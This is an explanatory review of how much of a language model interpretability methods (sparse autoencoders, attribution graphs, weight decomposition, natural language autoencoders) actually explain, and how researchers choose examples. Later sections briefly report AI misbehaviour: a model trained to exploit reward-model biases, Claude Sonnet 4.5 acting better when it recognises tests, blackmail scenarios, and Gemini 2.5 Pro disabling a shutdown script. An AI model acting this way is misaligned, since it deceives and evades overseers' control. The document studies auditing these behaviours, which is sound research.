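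The margin of error also applies only to latents that could have been sampled. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors rated 30 random latents per SAE, after removing any that fired less than once in 100,000 inputs. They looked for a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples and in weaker ones, and expected to make mistakes in both directions.

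A random sample can easily miss rare features. If one latent in 1,000 takes part in some unusual computation, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no such latents. Researchers who want to find them have to search for them, and selecting by relevance is a sensible way to do it.

In the invented example, an ordinary random sample would estimate the 23.5%, not the 48%. To estimate the 48%, researchers could draw units with probability proportional to their effect on the task. About 40% of the draws would then come from the 50 chosen units, and legible units would average 48% of all draws. With 200 draws, the margin would again be about 7 points. This method requires an estimate of every unit's effect. Scores like the one in PIE can provide these estimates with little compute, but they would still miss effects that appear only when several units act together.

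## Estimates of how much is left unexplained

A random sample of latents can't include anything the dictionary failed to learn. With artificial data, researchers can count the missing features because they put those features in the data themselves. On a real network, they have to estimate coverage by choosing some larger quantity and measuring how much of it the identified parts account for. Published estimates range from about a tenth to nearly all, partly because they are percentages of different quantities.

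### Percentages of different wholes

| The percentage is a share of | 100% would mean that | A high value can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations | the reconstruction equals the activation on every token | rare features, which add little variance |
| Damage to predictions from removing a layer | the network predicts as well with the reconstruction as without it | a large loss of ability, if removing the layer is very harmful |
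| A list of concepts the network knows | every concept on the list has a latent | anything that nobody put on the list |
| Influence along paths from input to output | every path runs through identified features | any step that the method holds fixed |

No formula converts one of these percentages into another. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAE designs with nearly the same explained variance recovered very different shares of the planted features. A latent also counts towards coverage even if no one can describe it.

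Explained variance has more than one definition. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) follows a common practice of dividing the error by the squared length of the activations instead of by their variation around the average. The paper acknowledges that the result is a share of squared length. Suppose the average activation accounts for half of the squared length. An SAE that always returns the average then scores 0.5 instead of 0, and one with a true explained variance of 0.6 scores 0.8.

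### The baseline in loss recovered

Loss recovered measures how much of a baseline's added error the reconstruction avoids. One common baseline replaces the activation with zeros, and a worse baseline gives a better score. Figures from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) show how much the baseline matters. Simplifying the weights of a small language model raised its error in predicting the next token from 2.71 to 2.94. The model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give an error of ln(50,277), or 10.83. The other two baselines in the table are invented.

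| Baseline | Baseline error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 10.83 | 0.97 |
| A milder form of damage | 5.00 | 0.90 |
| A milder one still | 3.50 | 0.71 |

Braun and colleagues report a different measure, which is how far into training the original model first matched the simplified model's error. It did so after 11.8% of its training. They cite a similar figure, 10%, for an SAE with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of OpenAI's GPT-4.

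Small increases in error greatly lower the score on the training measure because models improve very slowly late in training. Another version of the same model had an error of 2.72, only 0.01 above the original, but recovered 82.4% of the training. The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by about a fifth. Neither 97% nor 11.8% makes the size of that loss clear, and neither measures how much of the model anyone understands.

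### Concepts that have a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations and looked for latents that matched particular concepts. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) note in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that whether an SAE had learned a particular chemical element, city, animal or food depended predictably on how often that concept occurred. A concept had about an even chance of having its own latent if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so the threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule,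 a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

This coverage figure therefore depends heavily on the list of concepts. With the same dictionary, a researcher who tests capital cities will get a much higher percentage than one who tests villages. As with probing, the lists contain only concepts that people can name.

A missing latent also doesn't prove that the SAE lost the concept, because the SAE might represent a borough by combining a latent for London with one for local government. A latent that exists may be unreliable, since absorption can stop it from firing on some examples. The 60% figure is best read as evidence that the dictionary was incomplete, rather than as an estimate of how much was missing.

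### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels and colleagues studied the part of the activation that SAEs miss, which researchers sometimes call dark matter. On each token, this error is e = x − x̂, where x is the activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. If the error were random noise, knowing the activation would not help predict it.

They used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error vector e on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and they put the overall figure at about half. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length, and more than 90% in many cases.

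Larger SAEs mostly failed in the same contexts as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on a token by a constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's squared error on that token. The texts that a small SAE reconstructs worst are therefore likely to remain the ones that a larger SAE reconstructs worst.

The linear map splits the error into a part it can predict, the linear error, and a remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error. In the middle layers, wider dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. Suppose an SAE leaves 24% of the variance unexplained and half of that is nonlinear. If the nonlinear half doesn't shrink as dictionaries get wider, no dictionary of any width with equally few active latents can explain more than 88% of the variance. That assumption is an extrapolation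 from the sizes they tested. Allowing more active latents did reduce the nonlinear error.

A linear map can predict an SAE's error without making that error understandable. For example, if an SAE always returned zero, its error would equal the activation, so a linear map could predict the error perfectly even though the SAE had explained nothing. The linear maps in this study are large tables of numbers, and the probes for the error's size indicate where an SAE fails but not what it missed.

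Engels and colleagues tested legibility more directly by training two new SAEs, one on the linear error and one on the nonlinear error of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They had a language model describe 1,000 random latents from each and test the descriptions. Scores were about five percentage points lower for the nonlinear error, so it seems slightly harder to describe. However, the scores apply only to what the new SAEs captured. Those SAEs left 54% of the variance in the linear error and 59% in the nonlinear error unexplained, and it is unknown whether people could describe the rest.

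### Variation that the network never uses

Low explained variance can also make a network look less understood than it is. The network computes its activations from text, so some of their variance reflects regularities in the text that the network never learned to use.

Some of a model's activity is also a by-product of its computation. To approximate a smooth curve, a layer of ReLU units has to add up several straight pieces. If it uses eight units and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them, the activations can vary with the input in seven other directions without affecting anything. An SAE might still learn latents along those directions, and some could get good descriptions because they vary with the input.

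Suppose ten directions in a layer vary independently and by equal amounts, and later layers use only two of them. A dictionary that reproduces only those two captures everything that affects the output but explains 20% of the variance. Ranked by explained variance, it would fall below a dictionary that reproduces only the other eight, which explains 80% of the variance but captures nothing that affects the output.

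Some structure in a model does go unused. BERT's last layer contained information about phrase boundaries that the network didn't need for predicting visible words. But unused structure probably doesn't account for most of what SAEs miss. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to an SAE's reconstruction. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so neither part was entirely unused.

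The argument is a good reason to measure how much of a network's computation a set of features accounts for, as well as how much of its activations. The network's weights and outputs show which variation in the activations it uses, but explained variance doesn't take either into account.

### Scores for attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed such a measure at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained cross-layer transcoders, the dictionaries that PIE later used, to imitate a model's MLP layers, which process each token's activation separately. Substituting a transcoder for those layers gives a replacement model made largely of features.

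In "Circuit Tracing", the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 30 million features. The 18-layer replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, modest errors in each layer can add up and change the model's prediction.

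An attribution graph shows how tokens, features and error nodes contribute to one another and to the model's output on a single prompt. To build one, researchers add back the part of each layer's output that the features don't reproduce, as an error node, and hold the model's attention patterns fixed at their values from that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because of the error nodes. These nodes have no inputs in the graph, and nobody can interpret them.

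Let A be a table of the connection strengths, with signs removed and the inputs to each node scaled to add up to 1. The influence of one node on another along paths of every length is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Ameisen and colleagues use this to calculate two scores:

- The completeness score is the share of the inputs to nodes that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
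- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the tokens through features, without starting at an error node.

For one example prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph built with an ordinary transcoder for each layer had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

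The length of the paths can explain most of this gap. If 80% of every node's input comes from features or tokens, 64% of the influence remains after tracing two steps back from the output, and 41% remains after four. On a different example prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the reported scores.

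Shorter paths aren't always better explanations, though. When the model completed an analogy about capitals, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain through features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph merged into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works through the chain, the shorter graph misrepresents it. A higher replacement score could therefore come partly from leaving out real steps.

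Researchers also prune the graphs before reading them. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning setting kept 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70, and a stricter one kept 27 nodes and lowered it to 0.58. The simplified diagrams in the paper show less than the pruned graphs. The researchers chose not to score these diagrams because they omit steps that are necessary but that the researchers considered uninteresting.

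Neither of the graph's scores depends on whether anyone understands the features, so correcting a wrong label doesn't change them. For addition problems with two numbers up to 99, the researchers could plot what each feature did on all 10,000 sums. They found that they had mislabelled several features when they had only examples of text to go on. For example, they had labelled one feature as responding to sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

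The scores also describe the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. When the researchers perturbed features in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged much more after several layers. Coverage can also fail on unusual text. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why Haiku refused.

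### The missing account of attention

Attention layers move information between tokens, and these graphs left out why a model attends to one token rather than another. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph showed that Haiku continued with "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how the model picked out that name. Since the method treats attention patterns as given, a graph could have a completeness score of 1 and still omit this step.

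Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. An attention head is a unit that gives each earlier token a score and draws more information from tokens with higher scores. The score depends on the activations at both positions, so if each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

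score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + terms for errors and constants

Here aᵢ is the strength of a feature with direction fᵢ at the current token, bⱼ is the strength of a feature with direction gⱼ at the earlier token, and W contains the head's weights. In the Aunt Sally text, an important feature on the earlier token represented the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed this feature in the heads that carried the name forward, Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead.

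In a multiple-choice question, they found that attention heads attended to a feature for correct answers. Moving this feature to a wrong option changed Haiku's choice. The new method therefore explained why Haiku chose the option it had marked as correct. But they couldn't trace in detail how Haiku had worked out which option was correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs.

For the extension, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs between layers instead of transcoders to prevent errors from building up. But contributions through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, and the explanations may apply only to the prompt in question.

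### Decomposing the weights

Braun and colleagues, whose work comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where each product u_c v_cᵀ is a simple piece called a subcomponent and Δ is whatever the pieces leave over. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training penalises high importance. It also requires the output to stay about the same when the unimportant subcomponents are weakened or removed in any combination, including combinations that an optimiser has picked to do as much harm as possible.

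They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, excluding the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. The other 24 matrices yielded about 10,000 subcomponents in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were important for any one token.

The subcomponents and Δ add up to the original weights, so they cover all the decomposed parameters by definition. It matters more whether the important subcomponents are enough to perform the model's computation. The error was 2.72 with every subcomponent present and only Δ removed, and 2.94 with only the important subcomponents. An error of 2.94 corresponds to 97% by one measure and 11.8% by the other.

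The supposedly unimportant subcomponents also mattered under stronger tests. Braun and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most harmful way to weaken them, and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25.3 after 160. They argue that a good decomposition doesn't have to withstand every such attack, but the finding that 205 subcomponents are enough still holds only for a limited range of alterations.

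To check legibility, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It did about as well with subcomponents as with transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored cases where importance was below 0.1. They also measured how much discarding these less legible cases affected the model under study, and its error rose only from 2.94 to 2.95, which makes the omission less suspect than it would normally be. Most studies of transcoder features and SAE latents don't report such a figure for the cases they leave out.

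### How much of the network a prediction needs

If a prediction depended on only a small part of a network, researchers might be able to explain it without understanding the rest. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, estimated how small that part can be in 13 language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. For 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia, they kept the connections that carried the largest signals, set the others to zero, and compared the new predictions with the original ones:

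error = ½ Σ |P_full(v) − P_part(v)|

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The error is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Computation density is the area under the curve of this error plotted against the share of connections kept, from 0 to 1. If a few connections were enough to reproduce the predictions, the density would be close to 0. If the error fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, the density would be 0.5.

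The error fell roughly in a straight line, and densities clustered around the middle of the scale. In OLMo2-7B, keeping about 30% of the connections preserved only the top 20% of the probability, which was generally enough to get the most likely token right but not the alternatives. Density varied a good deal between passages and was higher for rarer words. Passages that were dense for one model tended to be dense for others, with an average rank correlation of 0.48.

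The tiny circuits that other researchers have found do not necessarily contradict these results, because the tests differ. Gao and colleagues tested whether circuits in a specially trained sparse network could choose between two continuations, while Kervadec and colleagues tested whether circuits in ordinary networks could reproduce the full network's probabilities for every token. A circuit can pass the first test and still fail to reproduce most of what the network would do on general text. This is a strong reason not to treat a circuit's success on a narrow task as evidence that it explains most of the model.

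However, the density figures are probably too high. Signal size is a crude guide to a connection's importance, and a better selection method might need fewer connections. Setting connections to zero can also push activations into ranges that never occur normally, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced each missing activation with its average. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The 2.1% of subcomponents in Goodfire's model does not directly contradict the density figures either, because Braun and colleagues trained the subcomponents so that as few as possible would be needed. A computation that uses many of the network's own connections could still use only a few better-chosen parts.

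### Descriptions that rebuild activations

The measures so far do not test legibility, which has to be tested separately. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) seem to combine legibility with a measure of how much is explained, because each explanation is written in English and scored by the share of the activation that can be rebuilt from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced NLAs, and Anthropic has used them to audit new models before release.

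An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, up to about 500 tokens long. The second tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The score is explained variance, computed after scaling all activations to the same length. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models and 0.70 in an independent replication on a Qwen model, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*.

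Part of the explained variance for Claude activations can come from restating the input, without any insight into what the model does with it, so a score of 60% to 80% doesn't mean that people can read that much of an activation. Before the main training, the researchers trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text, written by another Claude model that hadn't seen the activations. That alone gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that a description could also satisfy the training objective by repeating the original text word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find descriptions that quoted whole sentences from the text, although most of the content was not verbatim.

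Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. In an extreme case, the two copies of the model could number a million activations and pass serial numbers instead of descriptions. Twenty binary digits would be enough to reconstruct each activation perfectly but would explain nothing about it. Training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style discourage such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely lowered the score.

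A description in ordinary English can still identify an activation without describing it correctly. In an experiment for *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The paper predicts that the same test can't reliably separate a true description from a fluent one with a single false claim, because reconstruction rewards only what distinguishes one activation from another. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* recommends comparing each score with the score for a shuffled description from another text. That control tests whether a description is specific to its text, not whether each claim is true.

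Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as explained variance rose. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. They advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes, and they found some causal support for those themes. In a description of a half-finished poem, they changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", then steered Claude by the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. Claude changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

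Bazzani and Mossing tested whether better reconstruction makes the descriptions more useful. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks such as identifying a book's period or naming the technique behind a mathematical answer. Performance on every task improved during the first 100 training steps. By step 500, reconstruction was still improving, but performance on those two tasks had declined. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to a human reader with details that help more with reconstruction.

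They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones directly. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

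## How research groups choose what to study

A score for one attribution graph or description does not reflect the ones that researchers tried and left out. Authors choose which prompts to analyse, which results to publish and which tests to report. Several research groups have described how they make these choices, and their accounts give some evidence of whether published work makes models look more understandable than they are.

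### One prompt in four

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku performs tasks such as writing rhymes, adding numbers and refusing harmful requests. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples where the method worked, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even in these cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

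The one-quarter figure is rough. The researchers chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying, so the share could be quite different on ordinary text. It is also a share of prompts, so it can't be compared with the completeness score of a single graph.

Stating the success rate doesn't fully correct the impression that the examples give. Suppose a team tries 40 prompts, finds a clear explanation for ten, and publishes those ten while reporting that the other 30 attempts failed. Even if all ten explanations are correct, readers who look only at the diagrams will see only successes, and those who read the whole paper will learn that the rate was 25% but not how the failures differ from the successes. If the method failed at random, the ten cases would be a fair sample of the prompts. But Lindsey and colleagues say that the limits of their tools shaped their sample, so the computations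 they couldn't trace may well be of a different kind.

Their work on poetry shows how much a single example can leave out. Haiku had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, which is good evidence that it had planned the rhyme. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the dictionary may have lacked the relevant features.

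The team guarded against one kind of selection, picking cases because the interventions happened to work. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to settle on a case before testing it.

Interventions can still support an incomplete explanation. The researchers studied a model trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their known biases. Reward models are the networks that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was toward recipes that include chocolate. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for reward-model biases made this answer more likely, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But the graph showed that most of the support for "Chocolate" came from other features, including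 some for herbs, that didn't depend on the bias features. If the researchers had looked only for features related to the hidden goal, their intervention would have seemed to confirm that the goal explained the answer, and they would have missed the larger cause.

### Why researchers use weaker tests

Researchers also choose how strictly to test an explanation. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Leo Gao writes that the strongest metrics anyone can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero. Researchers therefore have to use weaker metrics to measure progress. Gao was giving a personal opinion, not the position of OpenAI's interpretability team.

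In one of the stricter tests Gao favours, which goes beyond simulation scores, researchers replace the network's real activations with those predicted from the descriptions. If the descriptions are accurate enough, the network should perform as well as before.

Even a small error rate makes it hard to predict from descriptions which latents will fire on a token. As a rough calculation, suppose each description in a dictionary of 16,384 latents wrongly predicts firing on 1% of tokens. Together, the descriptions would wrongly predict that about 160 latents fire on each token, in an SAE that might normally use 50. Yet each description could score about 0.86 on SAEBench's detection test if it caught every active window. The test uses 14 windows of 21 tokens, ten of them inactive. If errors were independent, a description would produce false alarms in about two of the inactive windows and be right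 about the other 12 windows.

Gao also says that teams have little incentive to adopt a stricter test, because they have to work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. Gao's own team made its test of weight-sparse circuits slightly stricter by replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over all the training text. Averages over only the task's prompts would be more forgiving. If every prompt contains an unfinished Python string, for instance, the average activation still carries that information. A reader who compared only the sizes of the circuits would not notice that the test was stricter. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more highly.

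Bushnaq (2024) observed in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that almost all SAE papers reported the damage SAEs do to a model's predictions on a linear scale, which makes it look small. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs available at the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. In a reply, Gao largely agreed and also criticised the zero baseline in the "loss recovered" metric.

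Incentives may not be the only reason for the choice. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that converting a loss into compute is difficult because the right scaling curve is hard to find. Some researchers may have used the more flattering measure because it was easier to calculate. Bushnaq was also giving an impression of the literature rather than a count of papers.

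### Judging features by their uses

Gao wants researchers to keep pursuing full understanding with stricter metrics, but Nanda's team has largely moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues argue that researchers should judge their methods by success on proxy tasks, which are practical problems on current models that resemble problems they expect to face with future ones. One such task is to discover a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. Another is to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. On this view, a feature can be valuable because it helps with a relevant task, even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

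The team reached this position after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. They improved reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but say they couldn't tell what this meant for an SAE's usefulness. They learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that probes built on SAE latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data, reasoning that an interpretable classifier should be more robust, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

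*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes on SAE latents with simpler probes where SAEs seemed most likely to help: with few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes and choosing the best probe for each dataset gave no consistent improvement.

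The choice of difficult conditions matters because an SAE can't add information to an activation. With plenty of good data, a probe on the raw activation should do about as well or better. An SAE could still help when data is scarce or unreliable, by pointing the probe towards meaningful concepts, but the results suggest that this advantage is small or inconsistent. They don't show that the latents are uninterpretable, since a latent can have a clear meaning and still detect a concept less well than a probe trained to detect it.

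In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says SAEs work well when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model and want hypotheses they wouldn't have thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, he says, linear probes and steering vectors do better. Nanda and colleagues credit SAEs with revealing, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. Sparse probing and similar metrics test SAEs on concepts that someone has already named, so they may not measure SAEs' main strength, which is suggesting unexpected hypotheses.

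The team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction from the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and SAEs did no better than this simple method.

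Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives two reasons why methods that examine a model's internals are now more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems.

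Researchers start this work from particular behaviours, so most of the features they find will be relevant to those behaviours. That makes sense for an investigation, but a growing collection of solved cases would be weak evidence of how much of a model researchers can explain.

Some researchers still think much fuller understanding is within reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata reports that almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in improved networks of the same size. If this held for language models in general, neurons chosen for a task would be little easier to understand than the rest. A rate for all the neurons in a layer is the right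 kind of evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone understands how the neurons work together. Gao's remark about random neurons in weight-sparse networks is less positive.

On the Alignment Forum page for *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter objected to letting practical payoffs guide research. The commenter argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress in the world comes from modest practical steps. Under DeepMind's proposal, researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they should limit the time they spend exploring and then test what they find on a concrete task.

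### When a task-chosen feature is enough

Someone can detect a known behaviour without understanding the whole network, but they need to know how often their detector misses the behaviour and how often it raises false alarms, both of which they can measure on new examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by which texts activated them and what the neurons contributed to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This method needed no labels, so it is useful when labels are hard to get. If labels are available and detection is the only goal, a less legible classifier may be the better choice.

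The test examples still have to represent the behaviour. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model openly reasons that it should lie. It could do perfectly on a test made of such cases and fail on more strategic deception. The detector would then look better than it is because of the examples the researchers chose, rather than the features.

The same problem arises with steering. According to Nanda and colleagues, several steering vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it might be in a test, but didn't make it more likely to blackmail someone. The model may have remained suspicious without saying so, or its suspicion may not have been what prevented the blackmail. A researcher who measured only what the model wrote about being tested couldn't have told these vectors apart from ones that changed its behaviour.

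An explanation of one behaviour can also be convincing without supporting a broader claim. DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down during a series of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence that confusion caused the resistance in that setting, but it doesn't show that the model would accept shutdown in other settings.

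Much stronger evidence is necessary for a claim that nothing else is going on. Let p be the probability, before an investigation, that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and d the chance that the investigation would find such a mechanism if it existed. Assuming no false alarms, the probability that remains after finding nothing is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If p is 20% and d is 25%, finding nothing lowers the probability of a problem only to about 16%. If d is 95%, it falls to about 1%. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about their own method, saying that it would very likely miss important computations, so failing to find a problem should reassure people only slightly. Their reported success rate is not an estimate of d.

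Trying more prompts may not solve this. If each prompt gave an independent 25% chance of finding the mechanism, all ten of ten prompts would miss it only about 6% of the time. But a method that can't detect that kind of mechanism will miss it every time. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that a perfect answer to any question about a model would require proof that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it, which the commenter considered unattainable.

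In a study of unlearning, for example, Shone and Dunlap examined models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models had become less accurate on questions about it, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The drop in accuracy was therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was gone, though it would be a sufficient measure if the aim were only to stop the model from answering such questions under normal conditions.

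Researchers can estimate d through audits with planted problems. One team trains a hidden goal into a model, and another team, which doesn't know the goal, tries to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar automated test and found that AI agents with access to natural language autoencoders did better than agents without them. Unlike most case studies, such tests record failures as well as successes. However, a method that finds planted goals may not find goals that arise during ordinary training.

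### How common is selection in published work?

These accounts come from a few researchers, mostly at large AI companies, who describe their own practice or give an impression of their field. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an annual overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering networks. The accounts show that selection happens and that some of the people involved consider it a problem, but they can't show how often it happens or how much it changes the average published result.

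Measuring that would require a sample of papers not chosen for their methods. For each paper, reviewers could record whether the authors drew their examples at random, filtered them first or picked them by hand, and how many attempts they reported. Reviewers would have to do this separately for the average scores and the illustrations, because the two can differ within one paper, as they did in Korznikov and colleagues' study of frozen dictionaries.

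A review of papers would still miss projects that never became papers, but informal reports can reveal some of them. In *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team includes minor findings that it is unlikely to write up formally, and asks readers to treat them like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The October 2026 edition has one new post, which describes an improvement to a method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers.
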